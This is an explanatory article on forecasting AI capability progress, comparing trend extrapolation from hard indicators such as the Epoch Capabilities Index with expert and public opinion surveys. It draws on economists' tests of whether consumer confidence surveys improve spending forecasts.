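# Hard Indicators and Expert Opinion Surveys in Forecasting AI Capability Progress

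## What are the two kinds of evidence, and what are they used to predict?

AI capability forecasting is the attempt to estimate what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Forecasters use two kinds of evidence. The first is measurements of things like the chips companies buy, the capacity of factories and data centres, the staff laboratories hire, and the scores of new systems on standard tests. The second is opinion, collected in surveys that ask AI researchers, experienced forecasters or the general public what they expect. Economists have long used both kinds, which they call hard and soft data, to forecast output and spending.

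Officials use forecasts of AI progress to set national policy, investors to allocate capital and laboratory leaders to plan research, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. An official can tie a decision to a forecast in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for instance, that plans that assume slow progress need revision once AI systems can finish multi-week software projects unaided. Policymakers also consult experts directly, so Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute set up a monthly survey of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

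### One question, two ways to answer it

One question in the website AI Digest's survey for 2026 asked respondents to predict the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that Epoch AI will have reported by 31 December 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the index to put results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which AI systems are scored) onto a single scale. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, the index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores for each model. The units have no inherent meaning. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

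Opinion surveys collect people's forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey that the forecasting group built with AI Digest. Each participant gives a best guess, and the organisers report the median. The previous year's round drew 421 people, most of whom AI Digest had reached through X and its newsletter.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed 169 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Traders also bet on the question at Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. In one snapshot of Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026*, they put 18% on a score of 165–170, 28% on 170–175 and 26% on 175–180, with the rest spread over higher and lower bands, so their midpoint was roughly 174.

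Forecasts from hard indicators extend a trend in measured scores, without surveying anyone. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 models that held the top score on release between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year and reaches 169.9 on 31 December 2026. The 90% prediction interval is 166.2 to 176.3, which accounts for error in the scores and the scatter of models around the line.

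The answers are close, but Epoch AI had later data. Cotra wrote at about the turn of the year, when the top score was 154, while Epoch AI used data from 1 September 2026, when the top score had reached 162.5. A fair comparison of the methods would give both the same information on the same day.

The scores behind Epoch AI's line are a **hard indicator**, a quantity that somebody has measured. An **opinion survey** gathers beliefs about numbers that do not exist yet, like those Cotra and the Manifold traders supplied. A **leading indicator** is a series that tends to move before the quantity one wants to forecast, and either kind of evidence can be one. Chip orders might rise well before the models that run on those chips appear, and researchers' opinions might shift early because researchers see systems that their employers have not released. Sarma and colleagues want governments to track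 several leading indicators at once, including both benchmark results and researchers' own assessments of how much AI helps them in their work.

### Inputs and outputs

Hard indicators of AI progress measure either what goes into making AI systems or what the finished systems can do. Input indicators count chips, factories, data centres, staff, and the compute (amount of calculation) that these make available. Benchmark scores are the usual example of an output indicator. Another is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

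The difference matters because an input forecast takes an extra step. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute developers will have in 2030 would still need a rule for turning compute into ability before predicting what their systems will do. Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* model, for example, projects when developers will have enough compute to match an anchor, chiefly an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity. It gave a median date of about 2050 for human-level AI. The compute projection rests on decades of price and spending data, but the anchor is a judgement.

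Sarma and colleagues see the appeal of basing policy on inputs, which officials can observe more easily than capability. But they call input thresholds crude because the same input can produce different levels of capability, companies keep many of the figures secret, and a rule that takes effect at a given amount of compute gives developers a reason to stop just short of it.

Output indicators, such as benchmark scores, measure ability directly, though narrowly. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best systems get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better. To address this, Epoch AI built an index that combines old and new benchmarks and so covers a longer period than any single test could.

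A survey can ask about AI capabilities or about the inputs to them. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about both in late 2025. One question concerned the best score on a set of hard programming problems. Another concerned the total capacity of the world's largest data centres, which was 36 gigawatts in 2024 and which the median expert expected to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Although capacity is measurable, the 2030 figure is still an opinion.

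### Three things to forecast

How useful either kind of evidence is depends on what is being forecast, and "forecasting AI" can mean predicting any of three things.

When forecasting a *benchmark score*, the forecaster knows today's value and usually several earlier ones, and the answer is a number that will be available on a known date. The Epoch question is of this type, and it is the only one of the three on which the accuracy of a trend line and a survey can be compared directly and soon.

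A *stated milestone* is the first time an AI does a particular thing. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, among them folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating the best human players of Angry Birds. Most milestones have no series of past scores that a forecaster could extend. Laundry folding had none in 2016, so forecasters had little besides opinion to go on. The date a milestone was reached can also be a matter of opinion. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, went back to date each achievement on Grace's list and found the job "hard and subjective".

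Some milestones, however, are points on a measured curve. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). A forecaster can also estimate this date by extending the time-horizon series, and then compare the result with the survey answers.

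*General human-level ability* attracts the most attention of any target and has the least data. It has never been achieved and has no agreed definition. Surveys of researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it did, a median arrival date of 2050. The question counts AGI as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it has, so expert opinion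 is used both to make the forecast and to judge whether it came true.

Some researchers have tried to measure past progress toward this target. Sarma and colleagues describe one attempt by Hendrycks and others, who score models on ten areas of human cognition and put GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the level of a well-educated adult. Two scores are very weak evidence of a trend, and the choice of the ten areas is open to dispute.

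Forecasters can also seem to disagree when they are only using different definitions. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 may mean that some laboratory will have it by then, while an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 is predicting its economic impact. Sarma and colleagues point out that both may be right.

### Probabilities, medians and the Brier score

A useful forecast includes a measure of uncertainty. For example, Cotra also forecast the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, would report by the end of 2026. The median was 24 hours, so Cotra considered higher and lower figures equally likely. The 20th percentile was 15 hours, which means Cotra saw a 20% chance of a lower result.

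"Median" also means the middle answer in a group, and survey reports mix the two senses ("the median expert's median year"). Organisers prefer the median to the mean because one extreme answer can shift the mean a lot. If five people answer 165, 168, 169, 171 and 250, the median is 169 and the mean is 184.6.

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure of accuracy is the **Brier score**: take the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), square it, and average over the questions. Here is an invented forecaster, with invented outcomes, on three questions about the Epoch index:

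- 90% that it passes 165, and it does: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- 60% that it passes 170, and it does not: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36
- 20% that it passes 175, and it does not: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The Brier score is the mean of these squared errors, about 0.14. A perfect score is 0, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. If the forecaster had said 90% on the middle question, the squared error for that question would have been 0.81 and the Brier score would have been 0.29, worse than saying 50% on every question.

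The score also shows the advantage of medians in practice. On one set of forecasting questions, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, reports a score of 0.111 for the superforecasters' median answers and 0.112 for their mean answers. The gap was larger for the general public, at 0.145 for the median and 0.159 for the mean, presumably because more of their answers were wild.

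A Brier score can be computed only once the outcome is known. For a numerical target such as the index, a forecaster can instead report how many points the forecast missed by after the year ends. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050 can't be scored yet, and may not be for a long time.

### Where opinion and measurement mix

The two kinds of evidence overlap a good deal, in both directions.

People who answer surveys also use hard indicators. Cotra's forecast of 169 is very close to the top score of 154 plus one year of growth at the recent pace of 15.5 points. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the reasons that participants gave in the earlier AI Digest survey, and many of them were extending past growth rates. Surveys can also add considerations that the indicators don't contain, whether or not those considerations prove correct. For example, many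 respondents argued that laboratories would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking benchmark because those scores would draw scrutiny.

Trend lines depend on people's choices. Epoch AI starts its line in September 2024, with the first "reasoning" models (systems that work through a problem at length before they answer), because it judges that the pace of progress changed then. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the change in April 2024. The choice of period can change the forecast considerably. Epoch AI's separate line for older, non-reasoning models rises by only 6 points a year, and extending it to 31 December 2026 gives about 147, compared with 169.9 for the newer line. Models had passed 147 by mid-2025, which rules out the slower line now, but a forecaster in early 2025 had to choose between the two without that evidence.

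Cotra faced the same decision when forecasting time horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The more recent pace might have been faster, so Cotra used judgment to raise the forecast to 24 hours.

A curve that looks like hard data can start from people's opinions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, extends a growth curve to forecast when AI will take over coding. The curve starts from an estimate of how much AI already speeds up programmers. One source for that estimate is an internal survey at Anthropic, in which staff put the speed-up at four times on average. Daniel Kokotajlo weighed that figure against lower ones from elsewhere and settled on two times.

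The same group later used several extrapolations to estimate when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Extrapolating from staff members' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028, while extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks gave late 2027. Choosing between these results takes the kind of judgement that surveys collect.

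Economists have a similar problem with consumer confidence surveys, because respondents already know something about jobs and prices. They address it by measuring the survey's incremental value, which is how much adding it improves a forecast that already uses the hard data.

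## How do economists test whether a survey adds anything to hard data?

Two surveys dominate the study of consumer confidence in the United States. According to Bram and Ludvigson's *Does Consumer Confidence Forecast Household Expenditure?* (1998), in the late 1990s the University of Michigan telephoned about 500 households a month, while the Conference Board, a business research group, mailed questionnaires to 5,000 and got about 3,500 back. Each organisation builds its index from five questions, two about present conditions and three about the future. Michigan scores each question by subtracting the percentage of unfavourable answers from the percentage of favourable ones and adding 100, so 24% favourable and 12% unfavourable gives 112.

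*Does Consumer Sentiment Predict Regional Consumption?* (Garrett, Hernández-Murillo and Owyang, 2003) reports a correlation of 0.43 between consumer spending and sentiment indexes in quarterly data since 1970. To measure what a survey adds to figures for income, share prices and past spending, economists forecast spending twice, with and without the survey, keeping everything else the same.

### The baseline regression

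The forecast without the survey is the **baseline model**. It is a regression, a formula whose weights make its predictions fit past outcomes as closely as possible. Bram and Ludvigson, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wrote theirs as

Δcₜ = α + γZₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where Δcₜ is the growth of real consumer spending in quarter t, α is a constant and εₜ is the error. Z stands for the hard data available by the previous quarter: growth in spending itself, growth in real labour income, the change in real share prices, and the change in the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills. Each of these four series enters with its values from the last four quarters, called lags, which makes 16 control variables.

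The next step is to add the last four quarters of the confidence index, S:

Δcₜ = α + β₁Sₜ₋₁ + β₂Sₜ₋₂ + β₃Sₜ₋₃ + β₄Sₜ₋₄ + γZₜ₋₁ + εₜ

If the survey contains nothing that is missing from Z, the four β weights should all be zero, apart from chance.

The test's result depends heavily on which variables Z includes. Croushore (2004), in *Do Consumer Confidence Indexes Help Forecast Consumer Spending in Real Time?*, traces how the Michigan index fared as baselines grew. In 1963 Eva Mueller found that the index helped to explain spending when the only other variable was past spending. In 1978 Frederic Mishkin added financial variables to an equation for durable goods, and the index lost most of its explanatory power. Similarly, Eric Leeper found in 1992 that the index helped to explain industrial production and unemployment until he added share prices and an interest rate.

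A survey's incremental value depends on the baseline it is compared with, and a weak baseline makes the survey look more informative. In AI forecasting, Cotra's answer on the Epoch index would look very informative compared with the trend line for older, non-reasoning models, but nearly redundant compared with the newer trend line.

### Is the gain larger than luck would produce?

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression accounts for. Adding a variable to an ordinary regression never lowers R², because the fitting procedure can give a useless variable a weight of zero. In practice, even a useless variable matches past data slightly by chance, which raises R², so a rise alone is little evidence that the variable is useful.

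The F-test compares the rise with what accident would produce. Here is an illustrative case, with invented R² values. A researcher has 119 quarters of data, 16 controls and four lags of sentiment. The baseline has an R² of 0.20, and adding sentiment raises it to 0.23. The larger regression has 21 weights to estimate (16 controls, four sentiment lags and the constant), which leaves 119 − 21 = 98 spare observations. F is the gain per added variable, divided by the variation still unexplained per spare observation:

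F = [(0.23 − 0.20) ÷ 4] ÷ [(1 − 0.23) ÷ 98] ≈ 0.95

If sentiment added nothing, F would average about 1 and exceed about 2.46 only one time in twenty. A value of 0.95 is therefore no evidence of a gain. Four columns of random numbers would also have raised R² by about 0.03 on average in this set-up. To pass the test at the usual 5% level, the larger regression would have needed an R² of about 0.27.

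Many studies report *adjusted* R², which penalizes a regression for each variable it uses. Adding a survey raises it only when F is above 1, and in this example it falls from 0.075 to 0.073. Published tables can therefore show a negative gain from adding a survey. They usually also give a p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least this strong if the survey's true weights were zero. These p-values often come from a variant of the test that allows for errors that persist across quarters, so the simple formula will not always reproduce them.

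Economists say that a variable "Granger-causes" the outcome if it passes this test. The term is misleading because, as Gelper, Lemmens and Croux (2007) point out in *Consumer sentiment and consumer spending*, it means only that one series leads the other and doesn't establish a causal relationship.

### Forecasting quarters that the model has not seen

All of this happens in sample, meaning that the same quarters are used to set the weights and to judge the results. An **out-of-sample test** judges each forecast on a quarter that was not used to set its weights. Bram and Ludvigson fitted their equations to data from 1968 to 1981 and forecast the first quarter of 1982. Then they added that quarter to the data, re-estimated the weights, forecast the next quarter, and so on to the third quarter of 1996, which gave them 59 forecasts.

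They then compared the forecasts by root-mean-squared error, the square root of the average squared miss, which counts large misses more heavily. They divided the error of the forecasts with the survey by the error of those without it. If the baseline typically misses by 0.60 percentage points and the version with the survey by 0.54, the ratio is 0.90, so the survey has cut the error by 10%. Ratios above 1 are common because a survey that adds little information still adds four weights to estimate, and errors in those weights make the forecasts worse. Bram and Ludvigson's first forecast used 56 quarters of data to estimate 21 weights.

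Economists usually use the Diebold–Mariano test to check whether a ratio of 0.90 could be due to luck, but the test is weak. Bram and Ludvigson report it but say they are sceptical of it, citing work by Todd Clark showing that out-of-sample comparisons miss real differences far more often than in-sample tests do. If a survey is highly significant in sample but insignificant out of sample, the in-sample result may have come from overfitting, or the out-of-sample test may have had too few forecasts to detect a true gain.

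### The encompassing regression

Another test starts from two finished forecasts and ignores how anyone made them. The researcher regresses the outcome on a weighted mix:

outcome = λ × survey forecast + (1 − λ) × hard-data forecast + error

Economists estimate λ from the data. If λ is 0, the hard-data forecast "encompasses" the survey forecast, meaning that the survey forecast adds nothing to it. If λ is 1, the survey forecast makes the hard-data forecast redundant. A value in between means that each forecast contains information the other lacks. For example, if λ is 0.3, and the hard data point to spending growth of 2% and the survey to 3%, the combined forecast is 2.3%.

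The equation is easier to interpret after subtracting the hard-data forecast from both sides. The left side becomes the error of the hard-data forecast, and the right side becomes λ times the gap between the two forecasts. So λ measures how far outcomes land, on average, from the hard-data forecast towards the survey, as a share of that gap. It can be well above zero even if the survey alone is less accurate than the hard data alone. Finding the best weights for future forecasts is a further problem.

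The encompassing regression suits AI surveys better than a regression on lagged sentiment because respondents supply forecasts in the units of the outcome, and it estimates one weight, λ, instead of 21. Epoch AI fitted its trend line to only 13 models, too few to estimate 21 weights. The encompassing regression still needs a fair number of outcomes and forecasts that differ. Cotra's forecast and Epoch AI's are less than a point apart, so the score at the end of 2026 can provide almost no information about λ.

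### Carroll, Fuhrer and Wilcox on the Michigan index

Carroll, Fuhrer and Wilcox (1994), in *Does Consumer Sentiment Forecast Household Spending?*, set the pattern for later studies. They tested whether the Michigan sentiment index added anything to a baseline of past growth in spending and income. Four quarters of sentiment data alone explained about 14% of the variation in the next quarter's spending growth. Adding sentiment to the baseline explained about 3 percentage points more than the baseline alone. Both figures are from Garrett and colleagues' summary of the published results.

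Jeffrey Fuhrer of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston described an earlier version in the *New England Economic Review* in 1993, with somewhat different numbers and more detail. It used quarterly data from 1954 to 1990 and controlled for four lags of spending growth, four lags of growth in disposable income, and the previous quarter's gap between total spending and income, since households that have overspent must eventually slow down. Sentiment alone explained 12% of the variation in total spending growth. Adding it to the controls raised the share explained by 5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.005.

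The result is statistically solid but small. Income and past spending accounted for 10–15% of the variation, so explaining another 5 percentage points shrinks the typical forecast error by only about 3%. Fuhrer also distinguished statistical from economic significance, and judged the added forecasting power economically modest at best, given the attention newspapers gave the index.

Carroll and colleagues also looked for the source of the gain. If people spent more because they felt better, sentiment would predict spending beyond its link to income. They found little evidence of this. According to Fuhrer, sentiment helped mostly because it predicted income growth, and spending moves with income. Households may know about a coming pay rise or lay-off before it reaches the official statistics. Carroll and colleagues concluded that sentiment probably has "some (though probably not a great deal)"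 of incremental power, as quoted in Philip Howrey's 2001 paper *The Predictive Power of the Index of Consumer Sentiment*.

### Bram and Ludvigson's comparison of the two indexes

Earlier academic work had concentrated on the Michigan index, mainly because it has a longer history. Bram and Ludvigson ran the same test on the Conference Board index and made the baseline harder to beat by including share prices and interest rates. Their data cover the 119 quarters from the first quarter of 1967 to the third quarter of 1996, and their regressions use the 115 from 1968 on. The baseline alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in total spending growth.

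The table shows what each overall index added to the baseline. The gains are in-sample increases in adjusted R², and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05. The error ratios come from the out-of-sample forecasts for 1982–1996, and a ratio below 1 means the survey helped.

| Spending category | Michigan, gain | Conference Board, gain | Michigan, error ratio | Conference Board, error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
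| Total | −0.04 | 0.09* | 1.014 | 0.900 |
| Motor vehicles | 0.05 | 0.05* | 1.019 | 0.930 |
| Goods except motor vehicles | 0.03* | 0.07 | 0.990 | 1.016 |
| Services | −0.02 | 0.02 | 1.081 | 1.029 |
| Durable goods except motor vehicles | 0.00 | 0.15* | 1.040 | 1.061 |

For total spending, the Conference Board index added 9 points and Michigan's added nothing. When Bram and Ludvigson put both indexes into one equation, the Conference Board's stayed significant, so it carried information that Michigan's did not. This method works much like an encompassing test, but compares two surveys instead of two forecasts. For motor vehicles, each index alone added 5 points, but the two together added 21.

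The out-of-sample results are weaker. The Conference Board index cut the error for total spending by 10% over the whole period, but none of its gains over the baseline was statistically significant. The gain came entirely from the 1980s, when the index cut the error by 14%. From 1990 to 1996 it made the forecasts about 4% worse. The largest in-sample gain in the table was 15 points, for durable goods, but the corresponding out-of-sample forecasts were 6% worse than the baseline's. Bram and Ludvigson left open whether the index would be reliable in future. Croushore repeated the exercise with the figures that forecasters had at the time and found no significant gain from either survey.

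Michigan's poor showing depends partly on a single recession. In a working paper with the same title, Bram and Ludvigson (1997) tested the Michigan index on data back to 1959, with the financial controls included. It added 7 points for total spending, with a p-value of 0.039. When they removed the effect of the 1990–91 recession, the gain fell to 1 point and was no longer significant. The Conference Board index's gain fell only from 11 points to 9. Garrett and colleagues attributed Michigan's failure to the financial controls, but these results suggest that the treatment of the recession mattered at least as much. It is hard to say whether the recession's effect should be removed. Confidence plunged after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and a pattern that rests on one such episode is fragile, but a sudden downturn is also when a forecaster would most want a confidence survey to help.

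The Conference Board's expectations questions, without the two on present conditions, did even better for total spending, adding 12 points. That figure deserves some caution because the same questions lowered adjusted R² by 0.12 for goods other than motor vehicles. In an ordinary regression of this size, four worthless variables can lower it by about 0.04 at most. The likely cause is the nonlinear estimation method that Bram and Ludvigson used to deal with errors that carry over between quarters. When Croushore tried to replicate the total spending equation with that method, the calculation did not settle on an answer for the expectations questions, although an ordinary regression found them significant.

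### How question wording may explain the gap

The Conference Board asks respondents how business conditions are in their area, whether jobs there are plentiful or hard to get, and what they expect for business conditions, jobs and family income six months from now. Michigan asks whether this is a good time to buy major household items and whether the family is better or worse off than a year ago. It also asks what respondents expect for business conditions over the next twelve months, the nation over the next five years, and their family's finances a year from now.

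Bram and Ludvigson tested each question separately in all five spending categories. The Conference Board's questions were significant at the 5% level in 13 of 25 tests, and Michigan's in 2 of 25. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25. For total spending, the Conference Board's question on jobs available now added 10 points and its question on jobs in six months added 9. Michigan's question on whether it is a good time to buy subtracted 1 point, and its question comparing the present with a year ago subtracted 3. Bram and Ludvigson concluded that questions about job prospects have the most predictive power and that comparisons with the past have almost none.

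This would also explain the motor vehicle result. People often buy cars on long-term credit, so their outlook for the next year or more matters, and the Michigan survey asks about that. Whether they expect to have work matters too, and the Conference Board survey asks about jobs. An equation with both indexes covers both concerns.

The 1997 working paper suggests another explanation. The Conference Board's expectations questions ask whether things will get better or worse, while Michigan's largely ask whether times will be good or bad. The outcome in these regressions is spending growth, so a survey that measures expected change rather than expected level has a natural advantage.

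These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. Nobody asked the same people both sets of questions, and the surveys differ in other ways. Michigan's index has about a seventh as many respondents as the Conference Board's, so its random sampling errors are roughly two and a half times as large, which would weaken the results for any question. Comparing questions within one survey avoids this problem. In the Conference Board's survey, the question on current jobs added 10 points for total spending, and the question on current business conditions added 4. But the order reversed out of sample. Forecasts with the question on current jobs were 4% worse than the baseline, and those with the question on current business conditions were slightly better. Only the question on *future* jobs held up well, cutting the error by 8%.

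### Why a survey can correlate with the outcome and still add nothing

Suppose income growth has a correlation of 0.7 with sentiment and 0.6 with spending growth, and sentiment is linked to spending growth only through income growth. The correlation between sentiment and spending growth will then be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, almost the same as the 0.43 that Garrett and colleagues measured. Yet a regression that already includes income growth will give sentiment a weight of zero.

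Suppose instead that sentiment's correlation with spending is 0.6, the same as income's. Income alone gives an R² of 0.36, and adding sentiment raises it to 0.42. Even a survey that matches the best hard indicator adds only 6 percentage points of explained variance, because most of its information overlaps with income.

Consumer confidence indexes overlap with hard data. Fuhrer regressed the Michigan index on real income, unemployment, inflation and a short-term interest rate for 1960–1990, and these accounted for about 70% of its movement. Households feel confident when incomes are rising and jobs are easy to find, and a forecaster can look up both. In Bram and Ludvigson's working paper, which left out recession quarters, the overall Michigan and Conference Board indexes each accounted for about 15% of the variation in total spending growth when used alone. But after controls were added,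 the Conference Board index contributed 9 percentage points and Michigan's contributed 1.

The same overlap is likely in surveys about AI, since many respondents to AI Digest's survey answered by extending past growth rates. Their answers could closely match benchmark scores without improving a forecast that already extends the trend.

A survey that explains little by itself can still add to hard data, so a weak correlation is no reason to skip the test. In Fuhrer's figures, sentiment alone explained only 4% of the variation in spending on motor vehicles, but adding it to an equation with income and past spending raised the explained share by 10 percentage points. Controls can remove movements in the survey that are unrelated to the outcome, and what remains may predict better than the raw index.

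How much a survey overlaps with hard data also depends on when the forecast is made. Michigan releases its sentiment index at the end of the month in which it collects the answers, while official figures on output and employment arrive weeks later. Until then, a survey is useful even if it only duplicates those figures. Fuhrer measured this advantage by estimating the current quarter's spending before its official release. Knowing the current sentiment reading cut the typical error by 4.1%, compared with 0.9% for current interest rates. Both gains are small next to the 23% from having the previous quarter's hard data.

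## What have economists found since?

In the 1990s, economists tested consumer surveys using official spending and income figures that statisticians had since revised, sometimes heavily. Forecasters at the time had only the early versions. A fairer test uses **real-time data**, the figures available when the forecast was made.

At a 2002 Princeton symposium, economists conjectured that surveys might do better in real time, because households know about their own pay and spending plans before government statisticians do.

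### Consumer confidence in real time

Croushore tested the conjecture with a data set that records the figures available to forecasters at each past date. For every quarter from 1982 through 2002, he estimated a baseline much like Bram and Ludvigson's from the figures then available and forecast the growth of consumer spending. He then repeated the forecasts, adding each of six confidence indexes in turn: the overall, present-conditions and expectations versions of both the Michigan and the Conference Board index.

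Five of the six indexes made the forecasts worse. The Conference Board's present-conditions index raised the typical error by 14%, which was statistically significant. Michigan's expectations index cut the error by 2.7%, which could easily be luck. Croushore then tried a simpler estimation method, changes in the indexes instead of their levels, and five definitions of "actual" spending growth, because the official figures are revised repeatedly. He found no significant gain in any version, and no gain larger than 2.7%. As he notes, his significance test is too strict for comparing two equations when one contains the other. But most of the indexes made the errors larger, so a less strict test would not have changed the results much.

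Croushore also tried to reproduce Bram and Ludvigson's best result for total spending, in which the Conference Board index cut the out-of-sample error by 10%. Using what was probably the same version of the data, he found that the index raised the error by 10%. Neither figure is significant, and his failure to reproduce the gain makes it hard to rely on.

The biggest improvement in Croushore's results came from removing hard data. Dropping income and the interest rate from the baseline, which left only past spending and share prices, cut the error by 16%. Adding any of the six indexes to this smaller baseline raised the error by 6.5% to 15%. So estimating extra weights can add more error than the extra data removes, whether the data are hard indicators or surveys.

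In the Los Angeles Times' *Study Sees Flaws in Consumer Sentiment Data*, Croushore explained the poor results by saying that "consumer confidence just reflects the past". People lose their jobs and then their confidence falls.

*Forecasting Consumption in Real Time*, by Lahiri, Monokroussos and Zhao, also uses real-time data but reaches the opposite conclusion, that confidence surveys significantly improve forecasts of consumer spending. It uses monthly as well as quarterly figures, and a factor model, which compresses many series into a few weighted averages that capture most of their common movement. Croushore had suggested that monthly survey readings might be useful. The disagreement probably comes largely from how a survey enters the forecast, since a factor model can use a survey without estimating four new weights for it.

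Results below the national level are mixed. Garrett and colleagues estimated retail sales from sales tax receipts in 43 states and the District of Columbia. After they controlled for income and past sales, the Michigan index was significant in 19 of the 44 places, compared with about two expected by chance. But in those 19, it increased the explained variation by only about 5 percentage points on average. *Consumer Sentiment* (2001), by Nicholas Souleles, used individual households' answers. Their expectations were biased, and the errors did not average out over almost 20 years, but their sentiment still helped to forecast spending after he controlled for past spending and share prices.

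### The gap between sentiment and spending in 2025

In spring 2025, confidence among American consumers had been falling for months while their spending held steady. In *Forecasting with Feelings* (2025), José Mustre-del-Río and Jalen Nichols of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City asked whether the fall should change the outlook for spending. Their baseline model used only current and past growth in spending and labour income. They estimated its weights on data from 1967 to 2019 to keep the pandemic from distorting them. They built six versions that added survey data: the overall Michigan index, the overall Conference Board index, both together, and the same three combinations of the surveys' expectations indexes. They averaged the six forecasts because averages are typically more precise than forecasts from single models.

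Over the previous 30 years, the averaged forecast and the baseline were nearly the same at every horizon from one to four quarters. Most of those quarters were also used to set the weights, which normally favours the version with more variables, so the lack of a visible gain counts against the surveys. For the next two quarters of 2025, the two forecasts were within half a percentage point of each other, and neither implied a sharp fall in spending. That month Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that "the link between sentiment data and consumer spending has been weak".

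Some economists thought the gap might close this time. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Elizabeth Renter, an economist at the personal finance company NerdWallet, thought so because the buffers that had supported spending were disappearing.

Consumer spending in November 2025 was 5.4% higher than a year earlier, according to The Capital Spectator's *Is Weak Consumer Sentiment Flashing A Economic Warning?*, although in January 2026 Michigan's sentiment index was still near its lowest level since 2022. KPMG puts inflation over the twelve months to November at 2.8%, so real growth was about 2.6%. The Kansas City Fed's models had pointed to growth between 2.4% and 3.0% in the second quarter of 2025. In May 2026, Axios' *Personal finance-economy sentiment gap widens* reported that spending was still growing while some measures of sentiment were at record lows.

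Spending had weak patches. CFO Dive reported soft retail sales for December 2025 and quoted Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics, who thought that spending could not keep growing at that pace because real incomes had nearly stopped rising. Because spending didn't collapse that year, we also can't tell from it whether sentiment would have predicted a collapse.

Economists have offered several explanations for the gap. The Chicago Fed considers a change in survey method and the possibility that people feel worse than their past answers and the economic data would predict. The Conference Board index showed much less pessimism than Michigan's, so part of the gap may come from the choice of survey. The Dutch bank ING points out that a confidence index reflects the median household, while high-income households do much of the spending. Official figures suggest that the top 20% of households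 by income account for more than 40% of spending, and Moody's Analytics puts their share above 60%. Econbrowser's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* suggests giving big spenders more weight in the index, which would probably narrow the gap.

Survey results also depend on what the question asks about. In the Federal Reserve's annual household survey, 73% of adults said they were doing at least OK financially in 2025, the same share as before, according to Axios. Their opinion of the national economy had collapsed, but their spending was more in line with what they said about their own finances.

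### Forty-two questions instead of five

The headline Michigan index uses five of the roughly 50 questions in the survey. In *The Forecasting Power of Consumer Attitudes for Consumer Spending*, Barnes and Olivei (2014) looked for useful information in the others. They chose 42 questions, of which 25 are about income and wealth, eight about prices and nine about interest rates. Many of these ask for reasons. For example, someone who thinks it is a bad time to buy a refrigerator can answer that interest rates are too high.

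Barnes and Olivei summarized each group as one series, its first principal component, which is the weighted average that captures as much of the group's movement as possible. They calculated each value from 1986 to 2013 using only the answers available at the time. The income and wealth series closely follows the headline index, but the interest rate series is uncorrelated with it and so contains information that the index lacks.

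Barnes and Olivei's baseline model included past spending, income, wealth, oil prices, interest rates and banks' willingness to lend. Adding the headline index barely improved the fit, as in earlier work. Adding the three new series improved it significantly, though the gain was limited. Part of the gain came from predicting income and credit conditions, but some remained after controlling for both.

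They also ran a harder test of whether the survey could explain errors in professional forecasts. They used forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists, and the Greenbook, which Federal Reserve staff prepare for policy meetings. Both already combine a wide range of hard data with judgement, so their errors should be unrelated to the household survey if it added no information. The three series, together with the forecast itself, explained roughly 20% to 40% of the variation in the errors for consumer spending, GDP and unemployment.

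Some of that is chance. The regressions contain seven variables, which would explain about 8% of the variation in the 88 quarters of Greenbook forecasts even if they were useless, and more for forecasts a year ahead, whose errors overlap. The test also used the same data that the regressions were fitted to, which overstates the survey's predictive value. Barnes and Olivei describe the survey's economic importance as occasional. The survey would have helped most in the late 1990s and in the recession that began at the end of 2007.

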